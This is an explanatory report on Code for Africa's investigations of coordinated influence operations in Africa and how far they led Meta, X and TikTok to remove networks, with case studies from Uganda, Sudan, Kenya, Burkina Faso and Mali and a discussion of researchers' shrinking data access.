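# Code for Africa's investigations and account removals by Meta, X and TikTok

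## How Code for Africa investigates, and how platforms decide to remove a network

Code for Africa is a non-profit network of civic technology and data journalism teams that works across Africa. Part of its work is investigating influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway public debate, usually while hiding who is behind them. Many of these run on Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), and the companies that own those platforms decide whether to close the accounts. Outside investigators can only publish their findings or send them to the company. Code for Africa has sometimes credited its own work with a removal. In DW Akademie's interview *Disinformation campaigns* (2021), Allan Cheboi, who led its investigative team, said that Facebook had taken down some harmful material about Uganda's election as a result of the team's research. It is harder to establish whether Facebook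 would have given the same explanation, because companies do not always say what prompted them to act.

### The organisation and its money

Code for Africa runs open data portals, a drone network and a set of air quality sensors, and it trains journalists. Most of its work has little to do with influence operations. An undated page on its website, *Empowering citizens through data-driven initiatives*, reports 115 staff in 22 countries and non-profit registrations in South Africa and Kenya. Justin Arenstein founded the organisation. Its staff list names Chris Roper as deputy chief executive, Cavan Davids as chief financial officer and Athandiwe Saba as managing editor.

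The investigations come from iLAB, a team of data and forensic analysts who worked from eight African countries in January 2023, according to Cheboi's slide presentation *Shadow Wars* (2023). Its sister project PesaCheck checks whether individual claims are true, and another, CivicSignal, studies the African media with machine learning tools and large datasets. The African Digital Democracy Observatory (ADDO), a coalition of research groups whose parent organisation is Code for Africa, publishes investigations and gives small grants to research fellows (Civic Tech Field Guide, *African Digital Democracy Observatory*, 2022). According to Cheboi, ADDO's members include academics, human rights groups, pollsters and commercial risk advisers, who pool resources and try to align their methods.

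Cheboi told DW Akademie that in Kenya, iLAB passes its analysis to PesaCheck and to verification desks in newsrooms, which turn it into stories. So journalists, rather than platforms, are usually the first to receive iLAB's findings, at least in Kenya. Around the country's 2022 election, a consortium led by Code for Africa and supported by the United Nations also contacted social media companies directly, inviting them to discuss their plans against hate speech and false information.

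Code for Africa's website lists Facebook's owner Meta, UNESCO, the World Bank and the French and German development agencies among its partners, without saying how much funding each provides or what it is for. DW Akademie, the media development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, has worked with iLAB since 2019 and names the German development ministry as a backer. Cheboi mentions Meta's support for work with media in the Sahel. In August 2026, Code for Africa and the research company Graphika jointly produced Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026), a study of invented journalists and experts who spread pro-Russian material in African news outlets, "with support from Meta". Meta therefore supports some of the research that might lead it to act. This presumably helps Code for Africa get Meta's attention, but it is not evidence that any particular removal began with a Code for Africa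 finding.

### One investigation, step by step

In March 2026 Code for Africa published an investigation of "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed geopolitical analyst whose articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom. Roper wrote the account that appeared as Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026), so what follows is largely the organisation's own version of its work. (Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper group, had itself published Godsin.)

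According to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command, Meta first found a network of Russian origin aimed at audiences in several African countries, closed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages, and tipped off OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI then investigated a ChatGPT account that had been used to write Godsin's articles, banned it, and described the case in a report of 25 February. Code for Africa's analysts started their investigation from that report.

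Code for Africa began by collecting the articles published under Godsin's name, of which OpenAI had counted 53. It confirmed 42 of them and found that at least 27 websites in eight African countries had published them a total of 77 times. (ADF Magazine gives slightly lower figures, 38 articles and 73 publications.) Of the 77 publications, 45 were on sites associated with one South African group, Independent Media.

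The analysts then checked whether Godsin existed. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a photograph online, led to an apparently real person in St Petersburg with a legal background and none of Godsin's credentials. The University of Oslo replied that it offered no programme in "International Crisis Management", the subject of his supposed master's degree, and had no record of a student called Godsin. The analysts could not find his books in any catalogue. His institute claimed to have been founded in 2022, but its web domain was registered only in 2025, and an email to the address on its site bounced. These checks are the strongest part of the investigation because they are simple, a reader could repeat most of them, and they all suggest that Godsin was invented.

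The evidence for coordination and attribution (identifying who runs or pays for an operation) is more mixed. The analysts compared texts and found that the website of the Strategic Culture Foundation, which the US government links to Russia, had repeated a Godsin article word for word two weeks after it appeared on a South African news site. They also noted that a Godsin article on the expulsion of South Africa's ambassador in Washington appeared two days after African Initiative, a state-funded agency in Moscow, reported an ultimatum to the ambassador on 16 March 2025. But it is ordinary for an opinion piece to follow a news report by two days. Code for Africa wrote that the operation "appears interwoven" with a wider pro-Kremlin effort, which is about as much as this evidence supports. The firmer evidence of Russian origin came from the companies. Meta traced the network to Russia, and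 OpenAI saw some instructions in Russian, which the user attributed to a manager.

Code for Africa contacted publishers. Vanguard took down Godsin's articles and one by another invented author, and a site called The South African removed its Godsin piece after the investigation came out. Roper does not mention any referral to a social media platform, and there was little left to refer because Meta had already acted. The investigation therefore cannot have caused the Facebook removal, but it added a great deal about the newspapers, which Meta does not control.

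iLAB uses other tests for operations on social media, which its analysts describe in Daily Maverick's guide for voters, *Malicious actors*. One test is whether accounts publish the same post at almost the same time. On 17 January 2024, a Facebook Page in Mali promoted a broadcast about Russian cooperation with Sahel states at 22:57:34, and six more Pages published the same post at 22:57:40. Another is copied text, as in 13 Facebook posts with the same claim about a Congolese politician's donations, from accounts whose administrators were mainly inside the country. The analysts also check an account's history to see whether it posts about anything else, and look for impersonation of real people. They treat political hashtags and national flags as a sign too, but this seems the weakest test because sincere supporters often use them.

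Seven people acting independently almost certainly would not post within six seconds of each other, but one person could openly run all seven Pages with a scheduling tool. To prove a breach of Meta's rules, someone has to show that the Pages hide who is behind them.

### What Meta removes, and what it can see

Meta calls the offence coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB). David Agranovich, the company's director of threat disruption, defined it for Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, as "any coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal" with fake accounts at its centre. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (December 2025) defines it somewhat more widely, as networks that work together to mislead people using false identities. This definition omits public debate and strategic goals, and "false identities" covers more than fake accounts. A real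 person who runs a Page that poses as a local newspaper fits the report's definition more easily than Agranovich's.

Neither wording refers to whether the posts are true. Meta enforces the rule on behaviour, whatever a network posts and whether it is foreign or domestic. This makes sense because much of what an influence operation publishes is opinion, and some of it is accurate. A Malian who sincerely admires Russia may write the same sentence as a paid operator in Moscow posing as a Malian, but only the operator is deceiving anyone. The rule also allows network removals, in which Meta closes connected accounts, Pages and groups together, including those with nothing objectionable on them yet. Meta argues on its *Security* page that this makes it harder for operators to come back than removing accounts piecemeal.

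Code for Africa could establish CIB with evidence that one hidden operator controls ten Pages, but not by collecting false posts, however many. The platform holds most of that evidence. Outsiders can see posts, posting times, profile details, the registration records of linked websites and sometimes the country from which administrators run a Page. A platform can also check which accounts log in from the same device or internet address, and who pays for their ads. In one African case in the 2025 report, Meta reported that a network of 67 accounts, 70 Pages and two groups had spent about $107,300 on ads, mostly in US dollars, South African rand and Nigerian naira. In Code for Africa's *iLAB’s fight against disinfo in the era of new technologies* (2022), Cheboi said that false personas make the real owners hard to trace and that closed groups on WhatsApp and Telegram are extremely difficult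 to monitor.

This is why an outside finding is usually a starting point. The clearest examples are two investigations by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a Code for Africa partner that is part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In April 2020, DFRLab found the core of a network that promoted a Congolese politician. Facebook's own investigation found dozens more assets, according to DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook pages rebranded to promote DRC politician* (2020), and in August the company removed 66 accounts, 63 Pages, five groups and 25 Instagram accounts. The gap was wider in a case involving a Tunisian communications firm. DFRLab found dozens of assets in an investigation that began in September 2019, and Facebook removed more than 900 in June 2020, according to DFRLab's *Operation Carthage*.

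Platforms also give information to researchers. Facebook gave the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, details of a network in the Central African Republic on 26 April 2021 and announced its removal on 6 May. The Observatory published its analysis as *One Face, Many Names*. Someone who saw only the analysis and the announcement might wrongly assume that the researchers had found the network themselves.

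Fact-checking is separate from investigating networks, but the two are easy to confuse because Code for Africa does both. A fact-checking partner rates a particular post, for example as false or misleading. The platform may then label the post or show it to fewer people, but the account normally stays up, and nobody has to establish who runs it. A Facebook label on a video that PesaCheck has rated is therefore not evidence of a network removal. The partner list includes Meta, without mentioning a fee or contract for fact-checking, and does not include TikTok, so it doesn't show whether PesaCheck earns money from this work.

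### What the companies disclose

Meta publishes the most about individual networks. Its list of disclosures shows that it began in 2017 with posts about single cases, then moved to monthly reports in March 2020 and quarterly ones in 2022. After a seven-month gap, it switched to reporting twice a year with the December 2025 report. It released the next report in March 2026 and one for the second half of the year in September. The September report also covers AI security and fraud (Meta, 2026).

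A typical CIB entry gives the number of accounts and Pages, the countries of origin and target, and sometimes how the investigation began, which is the relevant detail for Code for Africa. Meta cautions that its reports are meant to share notable trends and do not reflect all of its enforcement, so it may have removed a network that does not appear in them.

TikTok publishes reports on what it calls covert influence operations, with a brief entry for each network. From 2018, Twitter went further by releasing archives of posts from accounts it had tied to state-backed operations, so that researchers could examine the material themselves. It stopped doing this after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. X's later transparency reports have mainly given totals of suspended accounts, which don't show why X removed a particular African network.

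### Four grades of evidence

Because disclosure is this uneven, some claims that an investigation led to a removal are much better supported than others. Suppose iLAB publishes a report on forty Facebook Pages that pose as local news sites, and most of the Pages later disappear. This case and the endings below are invented.

| Grade of evidence | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Named credit: the platform publicly names the outside body whose findings helped it | Meta announces the removal of sixty Pages and writes that Code for Africa's report helped its investigation |
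| Unnamed credit: the platform mentions a tip or public reporting without saying whose | Meta announces the same removal and thanks "researchers in the region" |
| Self-reported removal: the investigators claim the result and the platform does not confirm it | Meta publishes nothing, and Code for Africa writes in its annual review that its report got the Pages closed |
| Removal that only followed publication | Neither side claims anything, and a journalist notices a month later that 35 of the forty Pages are gone |

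Named credit is the best of these kinds of evidence, but it shows only that the finding was useful, since Meta might have found the same network without it. When the credit is unnamed, several groups may also have reported the same Pages, which is quite likely when Code for Africa and DFRLab work in the same consortium. Self-reports deserve some weight because investigators may have private correspondence with a platform that they cannot publish, but investigators also have a motive to impress donors. DFRLab's accounts of its own role in the Congolese and Tunisian cases are also self-reports, unless a statement from Facebook supports them.

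Timing alone is very weak evidence that a report caused a removal. Facebook took about four months to act on the Congolese network after DFRLab found its core, so a removal one week after a report may well be the end of an inquiry that was already under way. The people running fake news Pages may also have seen the report and deleted the Pages themselves.

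## 2021 to 2023: removals in Sudan, Uganda, Kenya and Burkina Faso

The Ugandan election that Cheboi discussed with DW Akademie took place on 14 January 2021. Six days before the vote, Facebook removed a network that promoted President Yoweri Museveni, and Cheboi was probably referring to this removal. Facebook later explained how it had found the network, so his claim can be compared with the company's explanation.

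### Uganda, January 2021

The investigation began with ten Twitter accounts that repeatedly posted the same text in support of Museveni. Eight of them once quoted a tweet by the president's press secretary within about four minutes of each other, according to DFRLab's *Social media disinformation campaign targets Ugandan presidential election* (2021). One of the ten claimed to be a public relations firm, Robusto Communications, and another claimed to be a news site, Kampala Times. Their Facebook Pages listed the same phone number. The other eight accounts had matching Facebook profiles, and one additional profile mainly shared the two Pages' posts in pro-Museveni groups. DFRLab's first article described about a dozen Facebook Pages and profiles in total.

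DFRLab sent its early analysis to Facebook and Twitter. Facebook then removed 220 accounts, 32 Pages, 59 groups and 139 Instagram accounts, far more than DFRLab had described. Facebook wrote in its *January 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) that it found the network after reviewing information from DFRLab's researchers about some of the network's activity. About 512,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. One cluster praised the president and his party, another promoted his son as a future candidate, and a third commented on opposition Pages, especially those of the candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, better known as Bobi Wine.

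Facebook also linked the network to the Government Citizens Interaction Center, part of Uganda's information ministry. DFRLab later identified five of the center's employees among the owners of the removed accounts. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to Ugandan government* reports that the government's media center confirmed on Twitter that its employees had lost accounts. The rest of the network's ties to the government are less clear. DFRLab found no evidence that Robusto or a second public relations firm worked for the government. Facebook also removed a Page that apparently belonged to an opposition member of parliament, Cecilia Atim Ogwal, which condemned police brutality and did not campaign for Museveni. That removal looks like a mistake, possibly made because accounts in the network had amplified her posts.

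Twitter removed matching accounts two or three days after Facebook did (DFRLab has given both figures). On 12 January, two days before the vote, the Ugandan government blocked social media across the country, including Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp. Museveni complained that the companies were not treating the two sides equitably. The block was partly a response to an accurate finding about fake accounts.

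Code for Africa's contribution is unclear. Facebook credits only DFRLab, and DFRLab's two articles, both by its researcher Tessa Knight, do not mention Code for Africa. The closest link is a line at the end of a Daily Maverick reprint, *Social media disinformation campaign targets Ugandan presidential election* (2021), which says that DFRLab's Cape Town team works in partnership with Code for Africa but does not mention a contribution to this investigation.

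Code for Africa wrote in May 2022 that iLAB had helped to unearth "a disinformation campaign targeting the Ugandan election". This may well be true. iLAB could have passed leads to Knight that she did not mention, or reported other Ugandan posts that Facebook took down separately. But the claim is difficult to test because neither Cheboi nor his organisation has identified the accounts. The removal is self-reported, and it may or may not concern the same accounts as the Ugandan network for which DFRLab is credited by name.

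### Sudan, May 2021

There is better evidence of Code for Africa's involvement in Sudan, although it concerns the analysis of a network that somebody else had found.

On 27 May 2021, Facebook removed 83 accounts, 30 Pages, six groups and 49 Instagram accounts that Sudanese nationals ran on behalf of people in Russia. The Pages had about 440,000 followers. They promoted a planned Russian naval base at Port Sudan and food parcels from Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Wagner Group, a mercenary company active in several African countries. According to Facebook's *May 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), the people responsible had links to past activity by the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's online influence organisation, known for interfering in the 2016 US election.

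Facebook wrote that it began its inquiry after reviewing information about part of the activity, "shared by an independent open source researcher". Open source researchers work from publicly available material, such as posts and website registrations. Facebook did not give the researcher's name, nationality or employer.

DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook assets promoted Russian interests in Sudan* reports that the same researcher had tipped off both DFRLab and Facebook. Through a continuing partnership with Facebook, DFRLab had access to almost the whole network before the removal, including 29 of the 30 Pages and 79 of the 83 accounts. Knight wrote the analysis, and DFRLab credits additional research to Lukas Andriukaitis, its associate director, and Lujain Alsedeg, an investigative analyst at iLAB.

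The investigation that followed the tip found that many of the profile pictures came from the Russian social network VKontakte. The operators had cropped and flipped some of them, changed the colours of clothes and in one case added hair, so that searches with Google, Bing and TinEye found nothing. Only the Russian search engine Yandex found the originals. The Arabic posts mixed up pronouns and switched between formal and informal speech, which suggested that they were translations. On the network's most successful post about Prigozhin's aid, almost all the comments came from profiles that Facebook later removed. DFRLab does not say which of these findings Alsedeg worked on.

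Alsedeg seems unlikely to have been the unnamed researcher. DFRLab mentions the researcher anonymously near the start of its article but credits Alsedeg by name and employer at the end, and "independent" would be an odd description of someone on a partner organisation's staff. The tip could still have come from someone else close to Code for Africa, but nothing in either account suggests it.

Code for Africa describes iLAB's part as "helping to unearth an elaborate web of Russian disinformation in Sudan". The page gives no date or account names, so the phrase may refer to work other than the May 2021 network. If it does refer to that network, Alsedeg's research justifies "helping", but "unearth" is generous because Facebook already knew about the network when DFRLab got access to it. Cheboi later credited DFRLab with first observing Russia's use of food and fuel aid to win influence in Sudan.

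Code for Africa's statement does not mention any removal, so this does not count even as a self-reported removal. Facebook credited the discovery to a party it did not name, and there is no good reason to assume that party was iLAB.

### Kenya, 2022

In Kenya, Code for Africa had a more official role and direct contact with the platforms. According to Cheboi, the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the state body responsible for combating hate speech, validated 812 cases of hate speech and incitement during monitoring of the 2022 election. Facebook and Twitter had a higher share of cases than other platforms, and new cases fell after the results were announced.

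The figure of 812 counts cases that the monitors found and the commission accepted. It does not measure enforcement, because Cheboi does not report how many cases reached a platform or what the platform did with them. Most would have come under the rules on hate speech rather than those on CIB. Cheboi argues that some hate speech spreads through coordinated fake accounts, and his list of ways to make disinformation more expensive includes dismantling networks of such accounts and getting the main culprits banned, but he names no network removal in Kenya.

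Cheboi does credit Twitter and TikTok with flagging and labelling unofficial vote tallies that spread before the electoral commission had announced a result. He considered this helpful because his fact-checkers and investigators could not debunk such posts, presumably for lack of an official figure to check them against. He called these efforts "proactive" and did not present them as a response to iLAB.

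During the same election campaign, Odanga Madung, a Kenyan researcher and Mozilla fellow, published under his own name a Mozilla report on political disinformation on TikTok, and the company responded and removed material. The link between the report and the removals is much easier to establish in this case because there was one author, one report and a reply from the platform.

There is no documented case of this kind for Code for Africa on TikTok or Twitter between 2021 and 2023. The nearest is Twitter's removal in Uganda, but DFRLab supplied the analysis for that one. Platforms do act on private referrals without announcing it, and Code for Africa's meetings with them in Kenya would have been a natural time to make some. A removal in Kenya is therefore possible, but the meetings aren't evidence that one happened.

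### Burkina Faso and the return of a banned network

The removal that Meta reported in May 2023 has the weakest connection to Code for Africa, but it shows the most about what a removal achieves. It began with the Central African network whose details Facebook had given to Stanford in 2021. Facebook's *April 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) lists 46 accounts, 32 Pages and six Instagram accounts in that network. The company found the network through an internal investigation, linked it to an organisation called Aimons Notre Afrique ("Let's Love Our Africa", or ANA), and banned the organisation.

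The Stanford Internet Observatory found that nearly all the Pages were connected to one man, Harouna Douamba, or often published material about him. It believed the name was a pseudonym. Many of the Pages posed as separate pan-African charities but often repeated posts from Douamba's main organisations within 10 to 15 minutes. The Observatory also linked 18 websites to the network, mostly French-language news sites, and noted that ANA's website listed nearly all the news sites as part of its media group.

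In 2023, Meta removed 134 accounts, 142 Pages and 20 Instagram accounts aimed at Burkina Faso. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and Franklin, 2023) traced them mainly to Togo and to the Groupe Panafricain pour le Commerce et l'Investissement (GPCI), a political marketing consultancy there. The operators ran websites that posed as independent Burkinabe news outlets, used fake accounts to send readers to them, and praised the country's military ruler, Captain Ibrahim Traoré. About 65,500 accounts followed the Pages, far fewer than in Uganda or Sudan.

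Nimmo and colleagues judged this to be a "comeback attempt" by the ANA network. They do not give their evidence, which presumably includes login and device data that Meta would not publish, but the public evidence is persuasive on its own. Douamba ran both organisations, and the operators kept the same method when they changed the company name and country. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *Faces of the GPCI Network*, GPCI also claimed about forty media outlets, which it presented as the network of ANACOM, ANA's media subsidiary.

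Meta wrote that it began looking into GPCI "after reviewing public reporting about a portion of this activity". The most likely source is *Burkina Faso Under Influence*, published on 5 February 2023 by All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Wagner's activities. The report described coordinated posts from fake accounts and traced them to the network that Facebook had dismantled in 2021, now regrouped under GPCI. Meta reached the same conclusion three months later.

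The French newspaper Libération may also have prompted Meta's inquiry. On 27 March it reported that members of Burkina Faso's army were implicated in the killing of children and adolescents. On 1 April a GPCI outlet released a video accusing the French authorities of funding false testimony for the story, and that evening Libération's correspondent learned she had 24 hours to leave the country. On 13 April the newspaper published an investigation that tied the smear campaign to GPCI, according to Reporters Without Borders' *Smear campaign targets three journalists in Burkina Faso and two French journalists*. However, Meta's report covers the first quarter of 2023, and if the company opened its inquiry during that quarter, the April article came too late to prompt it.

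Whoever was credited for this removal was not named, but All Eyes on Wagner has a much better claim to the credit than anyone else. Code for Africa is not known to have claimed that it prompted the removal.

GPCI kept operating after the removal. Reporters Without Borders noted that new Pages had replaced the ones Facebook shut and that the websites were still active. The research company Kharon found that at least three more sites with similar articles had been registered in June 2023 and shared an internet address with GPCI's existing sites. It also found that on 15 August the Facebook Page of a pro-government group in Burkina Faso posted images with the logo of a GPCI outlet. The images are weaker evidence of a comeback, because sincere supporters can share propaganda too.

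All Eyes on Wagner later traced six more sites to registrations on 20 and 21 September 2023 by a single webmaster, who had also registered older GPCI sites. It listed nine of the network's older sites that were still online, and six of those nine are on the list of GPCI websites that Meta had published in May. Meta can block links to such sites on Facebook, but it cannot take them offline. As long as they remain up, an operator who loses 142 Pages needs only new Pages to bring readers back. The European Union took a different approach on 16 December 2024 and imposed sanctions on GPCI and Douamba, as EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* records. (The EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

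### Joint research and the names in Meta's reports

Code for Africa's joint work with other organisations complicates all of this. By January 2023, it led four consortia that tracked influence operations in 21 African countries, with DFRLab among the partners, according to Cheboi. The best example of their joint publications is *The Disinformation Landscape in West Africa and Beyond* (le Roux and Knight, 2023), a study of Russian and other influence campaigns. Le Roux and Knight worked for DFRLab, and the cover adds "With contributions from Code for Africa". The report lists Cheboi, Arenstein and Christian Ngnie as the contributors.

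That is a fair way to credit colleagues on a long study, but it is little help in tracing a removal. If Meta had closed a set of Malian Pages after reading the study, it might have thanked DFRLab, whose name is on the publication, even if Ngnie had found every Page. Code for Africa could then have reasonably claimed the result, and an outsider could not have checked the claim. The study cannot have been the "public reporting" behind the GPCI removal, even though Burkina Faso is one of its main subjects, because DFRLab published it on 29 June 2023, after Meta's announcement.

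The Meta reports that disclosed the Ugandan, Sudanese and GPCI removals do not name Code for Africa, nor does Facebook's summary of the April 2021 report on ANA and other networks. Together, the four documents cover 19 networks.

| Report | Networks | Outside sources named | Outside sources left unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 2 | DFRLab (Uganda) | None |
| April 2021 (summary) | 9 | The news organisation Bukvy and the FBI (two networks in Ukraine) | None |
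| May 2021 | 2 | Graphika (Pakistan) | A researcher (Sudan) |
| First quarter of 2023 | 6 | Microsoft (Iran) and Reuters (Venezuela and the United States) | "Public reporting" (Togo and Burkina Faso) |

None of these four reports credits Code for Africa by name. The company published many other reports between 2021 and 2023 that this count does not cover, and those could include a credit.

How much the absence of Code for Africa's name means depends on the case. Meta named an outside source for six of the 19 networks, so it was often willing to do so. In Uganda it named DFRLab and could easily have added a partner, so the omission is some evidence that Code for Africa was not involved there. In the other two African cases with an outside source, Meta named nobody. The researcher in Sudan may have asked for anonymity, but All Eyes on Wagner, if it was the source in the other case, had published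 its findings openly and still was not mentioned. An African investigator whose published work helped Meta in 2023 could not count on being credited.

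## Since 2022: unanswered reports, lost data access and weaker partnerships

Sometimes a platform neither removes the accounts that investigators report nor credits their work. This is not always the platform's fault, because evidence of coordination alone does not prove a breach of Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB).

### Pages that stayed up

DFRLab's *Pro-Russian Facebook assets in Mali coordinated support for Wagner Group, anti-democracy protests* (2022) describes five Pages, run from within Mali, with a combined following of more than 140,000. They supported postponing elections and promoted Wagner before its mercenaries officially arrived. More than a third of the 23,685 posts DFRLab reviewed appeared within 60 seconds of one another, and the Pages shared telephone numbers. After DFRLab published its findings in February, the largest Page, FAMA24, grew from just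 over 90,000 followers to more than 100,000 by 19 June, according to le Roux and Knight.

DFRLab does not mention reporting the Pages to Facebook or receiving a reply. Facebook might have left them alone because DFRLab demonstrated coordination but identified no fake accounts. Meta's *January 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2022) limits CIB to efforts in which "fake accounts are central to the operation". One of the shared numbers had been the contact for a blood drive and a marathon in 2019, which points more to a real local association than to a front.

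Cases in two neighbouring countries show how much coordination and fake accounts matter to whether Meta removes a network. In Burkina Faso, mentions of Wagner on locally run Pages rose 19-fold in September 2021, and the Pages spread false claims about its soldiers. However, DFRLab's *Local support for Russia increased on Facebook before Burkina Faso military coup* (2022) reports no significant coordination among them, so there was no case for a network removal. In Côte d'Ivoire, a man in Abidjan used fake and duplicate profiles to run pro-Russian Pages and a former dating group with more than 62,000 members. He was less sophisticated than the people behind the Malian Pages, but his fake accounts broke Meta's rules. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin Telegram channel linked to inauthentic Facebook assets from Côte d'Ivoire* (2022) reports that Meta removed his network under its broader rules on inauthentic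 behaviour because one real person ran it.

It is harder to explain why Meta left up the Pages described in *Come for the memes, stay for the Kremlin propaganda* (2023), by the technology watchdog Reset. Reset found at least 57 French-language Pages with 5.1 million followers. They typically attracted an audience with jokes, memes and pictures of models before being renamed as news outlets and posting pro-Kremlin videos. Some shared email addresses or cover photos, and many of their posts had more shares than likes, which Reset considered a sign of artificial promotion. The network gained 1.9 million followers between 1 March and 25 June 2023. Only four Pages had disappeared since Reset began monitoring the network in April. The Intercept's *A Pro-Putin Facebook Network Is Pumping French-Language Propaganda Into Africa* gives 53 Pages and 4.3 million followers, and the four deletions may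 account for the lower number of Pages.

Reset argued that the Pages broke the CIB rule because they posed as media outlets. This argument is stronger than any that could be made about the Malian Pages, but Reset could not find a common owner. The administrators were in countries including Belgium, Germany, Cameroon and South Africa. Kevin Limonier, a professor at Paris 8 University, told The Intercept that the Pages might belong to a central strategy or to "entrepreneurs of influence", who act on their own in the hope of a reward from Russia. A man who answered one Page's telephone number said he had lost his contract with Ebene Media TV, the outlet whose videos nearly all the Pages had shared. Somebody may therefore have paid for distribution, although the man gave no details and ended the call.

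Meta did not explain why the Pages were still up. Its spokesperson said it was committed to monitoring content in Africa and pointed to its removal of the GPCI network in Burkina Faso, which had roughly an eightieth of the followers that Reset counted. Staff shortages may have contributed, since Meta was cutting 10,000 jobs that year, including some in teams that investigated election disinformation and coordinated trolling. Neither Reset nor The Intercept mentions anyone reporting the network to Meta before the press inquiry, so it seems more likely that Meta failed to detect the network than that it refused to act on a tip.

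A later case suggests that a Page's intended audience may affect how Meta responds. DFRLab's *Pro-Russian Facebook pages spread anti-French, anti-UN content in West Africa* (2024) covers sixteen Pages, most of which posed as French patriots or Africans living in France. Twelve were gone by the time DFRLab published, and the four that remained were the ones aimed at Africa. Meta also acted quickly on "La Droite arrive", a Page created on 12 June 2024 during France's snap election campaign. It removed the Page on 3 July, four days before the second round, according to Alliance4Europe's *From Africa with a Russian Agenda*. Meta may have paid more attention to a French election. The difference doesn't prove that it neglected the Pages aimed at Africa, though, because they also relied less on advertising, which Meta reviews before running.

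Ordinary reports can go unanswered. A fact-checker named Olayinka told the Nigerian outlet ICIR that he had reported two advertisers to Facebook and heard nothing. Meta quickly removed one advertiser's content, but the other's ad stayed up for days until its creator withdrew it. Olayinka could not tell whether his report had contributed to the removal. Nigerian interviewees in Paradigm Initiative's *Africa Facing Down Disinformation* (2026) felt that platforms rarely responded fast enough or with enough knowledge of local languages and conditions.

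Failure to act on reports can do much more harm than a misleading ad. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook posts targeted Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor. According to CIPESA (2026), a digital rights organisation based in Uganda, the posts stayed online for eight days after his son reported them, and Facebook removed them only after gunmen had killed Meareg. CIPESA attributes such failures partly to weak moderation in Amharic and Tigrinya. Facebook failed to enforce its rules on harmful content, and enforcing them did not require proof that a network existed.

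### The data that investigators lost

Proving coordination takes a lot of data. For the Malian study, DFRLab used CrowdTangle, Meta's free tool for searching public posts, to compare posting times and find the shared telephone numbers. Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. iLAB's example of seven Malian Pages posting within six seconds dates from seven months before the closure. An analyst reading the Pages by hand would miss that timing because Facebook normally displays post times only to the minute.

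Meta introduced its replacement, the Meta Content Library, in November 2023. Applicants had to belong to an academic or other non-profit institution, and a research consortium at the University of Michigan reviewed their applications. Code for Africa could apply because it is a registered non-profit, but a commercial newspaper that publishes Code for Africa's findings could not. Researchers also have to do much of their large-scale analysis inside a secure environment, which protects users' privacy but makes it harder to give reporters the underlying posts to check.

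Without CrowdTangle, analysts can still search for copied photographs, look up website registrations and, for many Pages, see which countries the administrators are in. DFRLab used Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements, to connect the two halves of the network in its 2024 investigation. Payment details for ads on a French "patriot" Page led it to a Page about the Central African Republic. This method only works if the operators buy ads.

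Twitter restricted the collection of posts earlier, announcing in February 2023 that it would end free access to the data interface researchers had used to download posts in bulk. One replacement plan cost $100 a month and let a subscriber read 10,000 posts, fewer than half the number in the Malian study. X has since changed its prices. An analyst can still notice ten accounts repeating the same sentence, as in Uganda in 2021, but checking whether another two hundred are doing it costs much more.

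European law offers African researchers little help. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but only to study risks within the EU. Research on a campaign from Mali might qualify if the campaign targeted French voters, but not if it targeted Malians. Reset argued that the Act's protections should also benefit African users.

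Removals can also destroy evidence. Meta took down the Ivorian network while DFRLab was still investigating it, apparently by accident, so DFRLab could not finish archiving the accounts.

### ARTICLE 19's complaint

Some critics want Meta to disclose more about the removals it does make. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, complained about two removals that Facebook reported in June 2021. In Sudan, Facebook had removed 53 accounts, 51 Pages, three groups and 18 Instagram accounts after a tip that it credited to researchers at Valent Projects, a digital agency. It linked them to people including associates of the Future Movement for Reform and Development, a political party. This network was separate from the Russian-backed one Facebook removed that May. In Ethiopia, it had removed 62 accounts, 49 Pages, 26 groups and 32 Instagram accounts after an internal investigation, and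 linked them to people associated with the Information Network Security Agency, a government body.

ARTICLE 19 objected that Facebook had not published what Valent told it or said whether the Sudanese account holders could respond before losing their accounts. It argued that the missing detail in the Ethiopian case prevented citizens from examining their government's conduct. It asked the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, to investigate why Facebook had removed the accounts instead of just suspending them.

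Facebook has good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Operators who learn which shared device or login gave them away will avoid the mistake next time. The evidence may include personal data about people who did nothing wrong, and publishing a tip could expose a source in a dangerous country. Advance notice would also give operators time to delete material and move their followers elsewhere.

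Facebook can still offer an appeal after a removal, or let trusted outsiders check its conclusions. It had already given DFRLab access to most of the Russian-backed Sudanese network before removing the network. ARTICLE 19 therefore has a stronger case for the right to respond than for publishing the tip. For example, the opposition politician in Uganda whose Page Facebook apparently removed by mistake would have needed an appeal more than a longer report.

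### Fact-checking and funding

On 7 January 2025, Meta decided to end its fact-checking programme in the United States, where it replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Some coverage made the decision sound worldwide. The introduction to Sovon's *The impact on the African continent of Meta scrapping its fact-checking program* doesn't mention that it was limited to the US, but Ass Momar Lo, the Africa Check researcher interviewed in the piece, specified that Meta had ended the programme there.

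In September 2026 the programme was still running in other regions. That month Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and said it hoped they would end the need for professional fact-checking there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta gave no date for the change, and the test did not include any African country. The Oversight Board objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work and could not adequately replace it.

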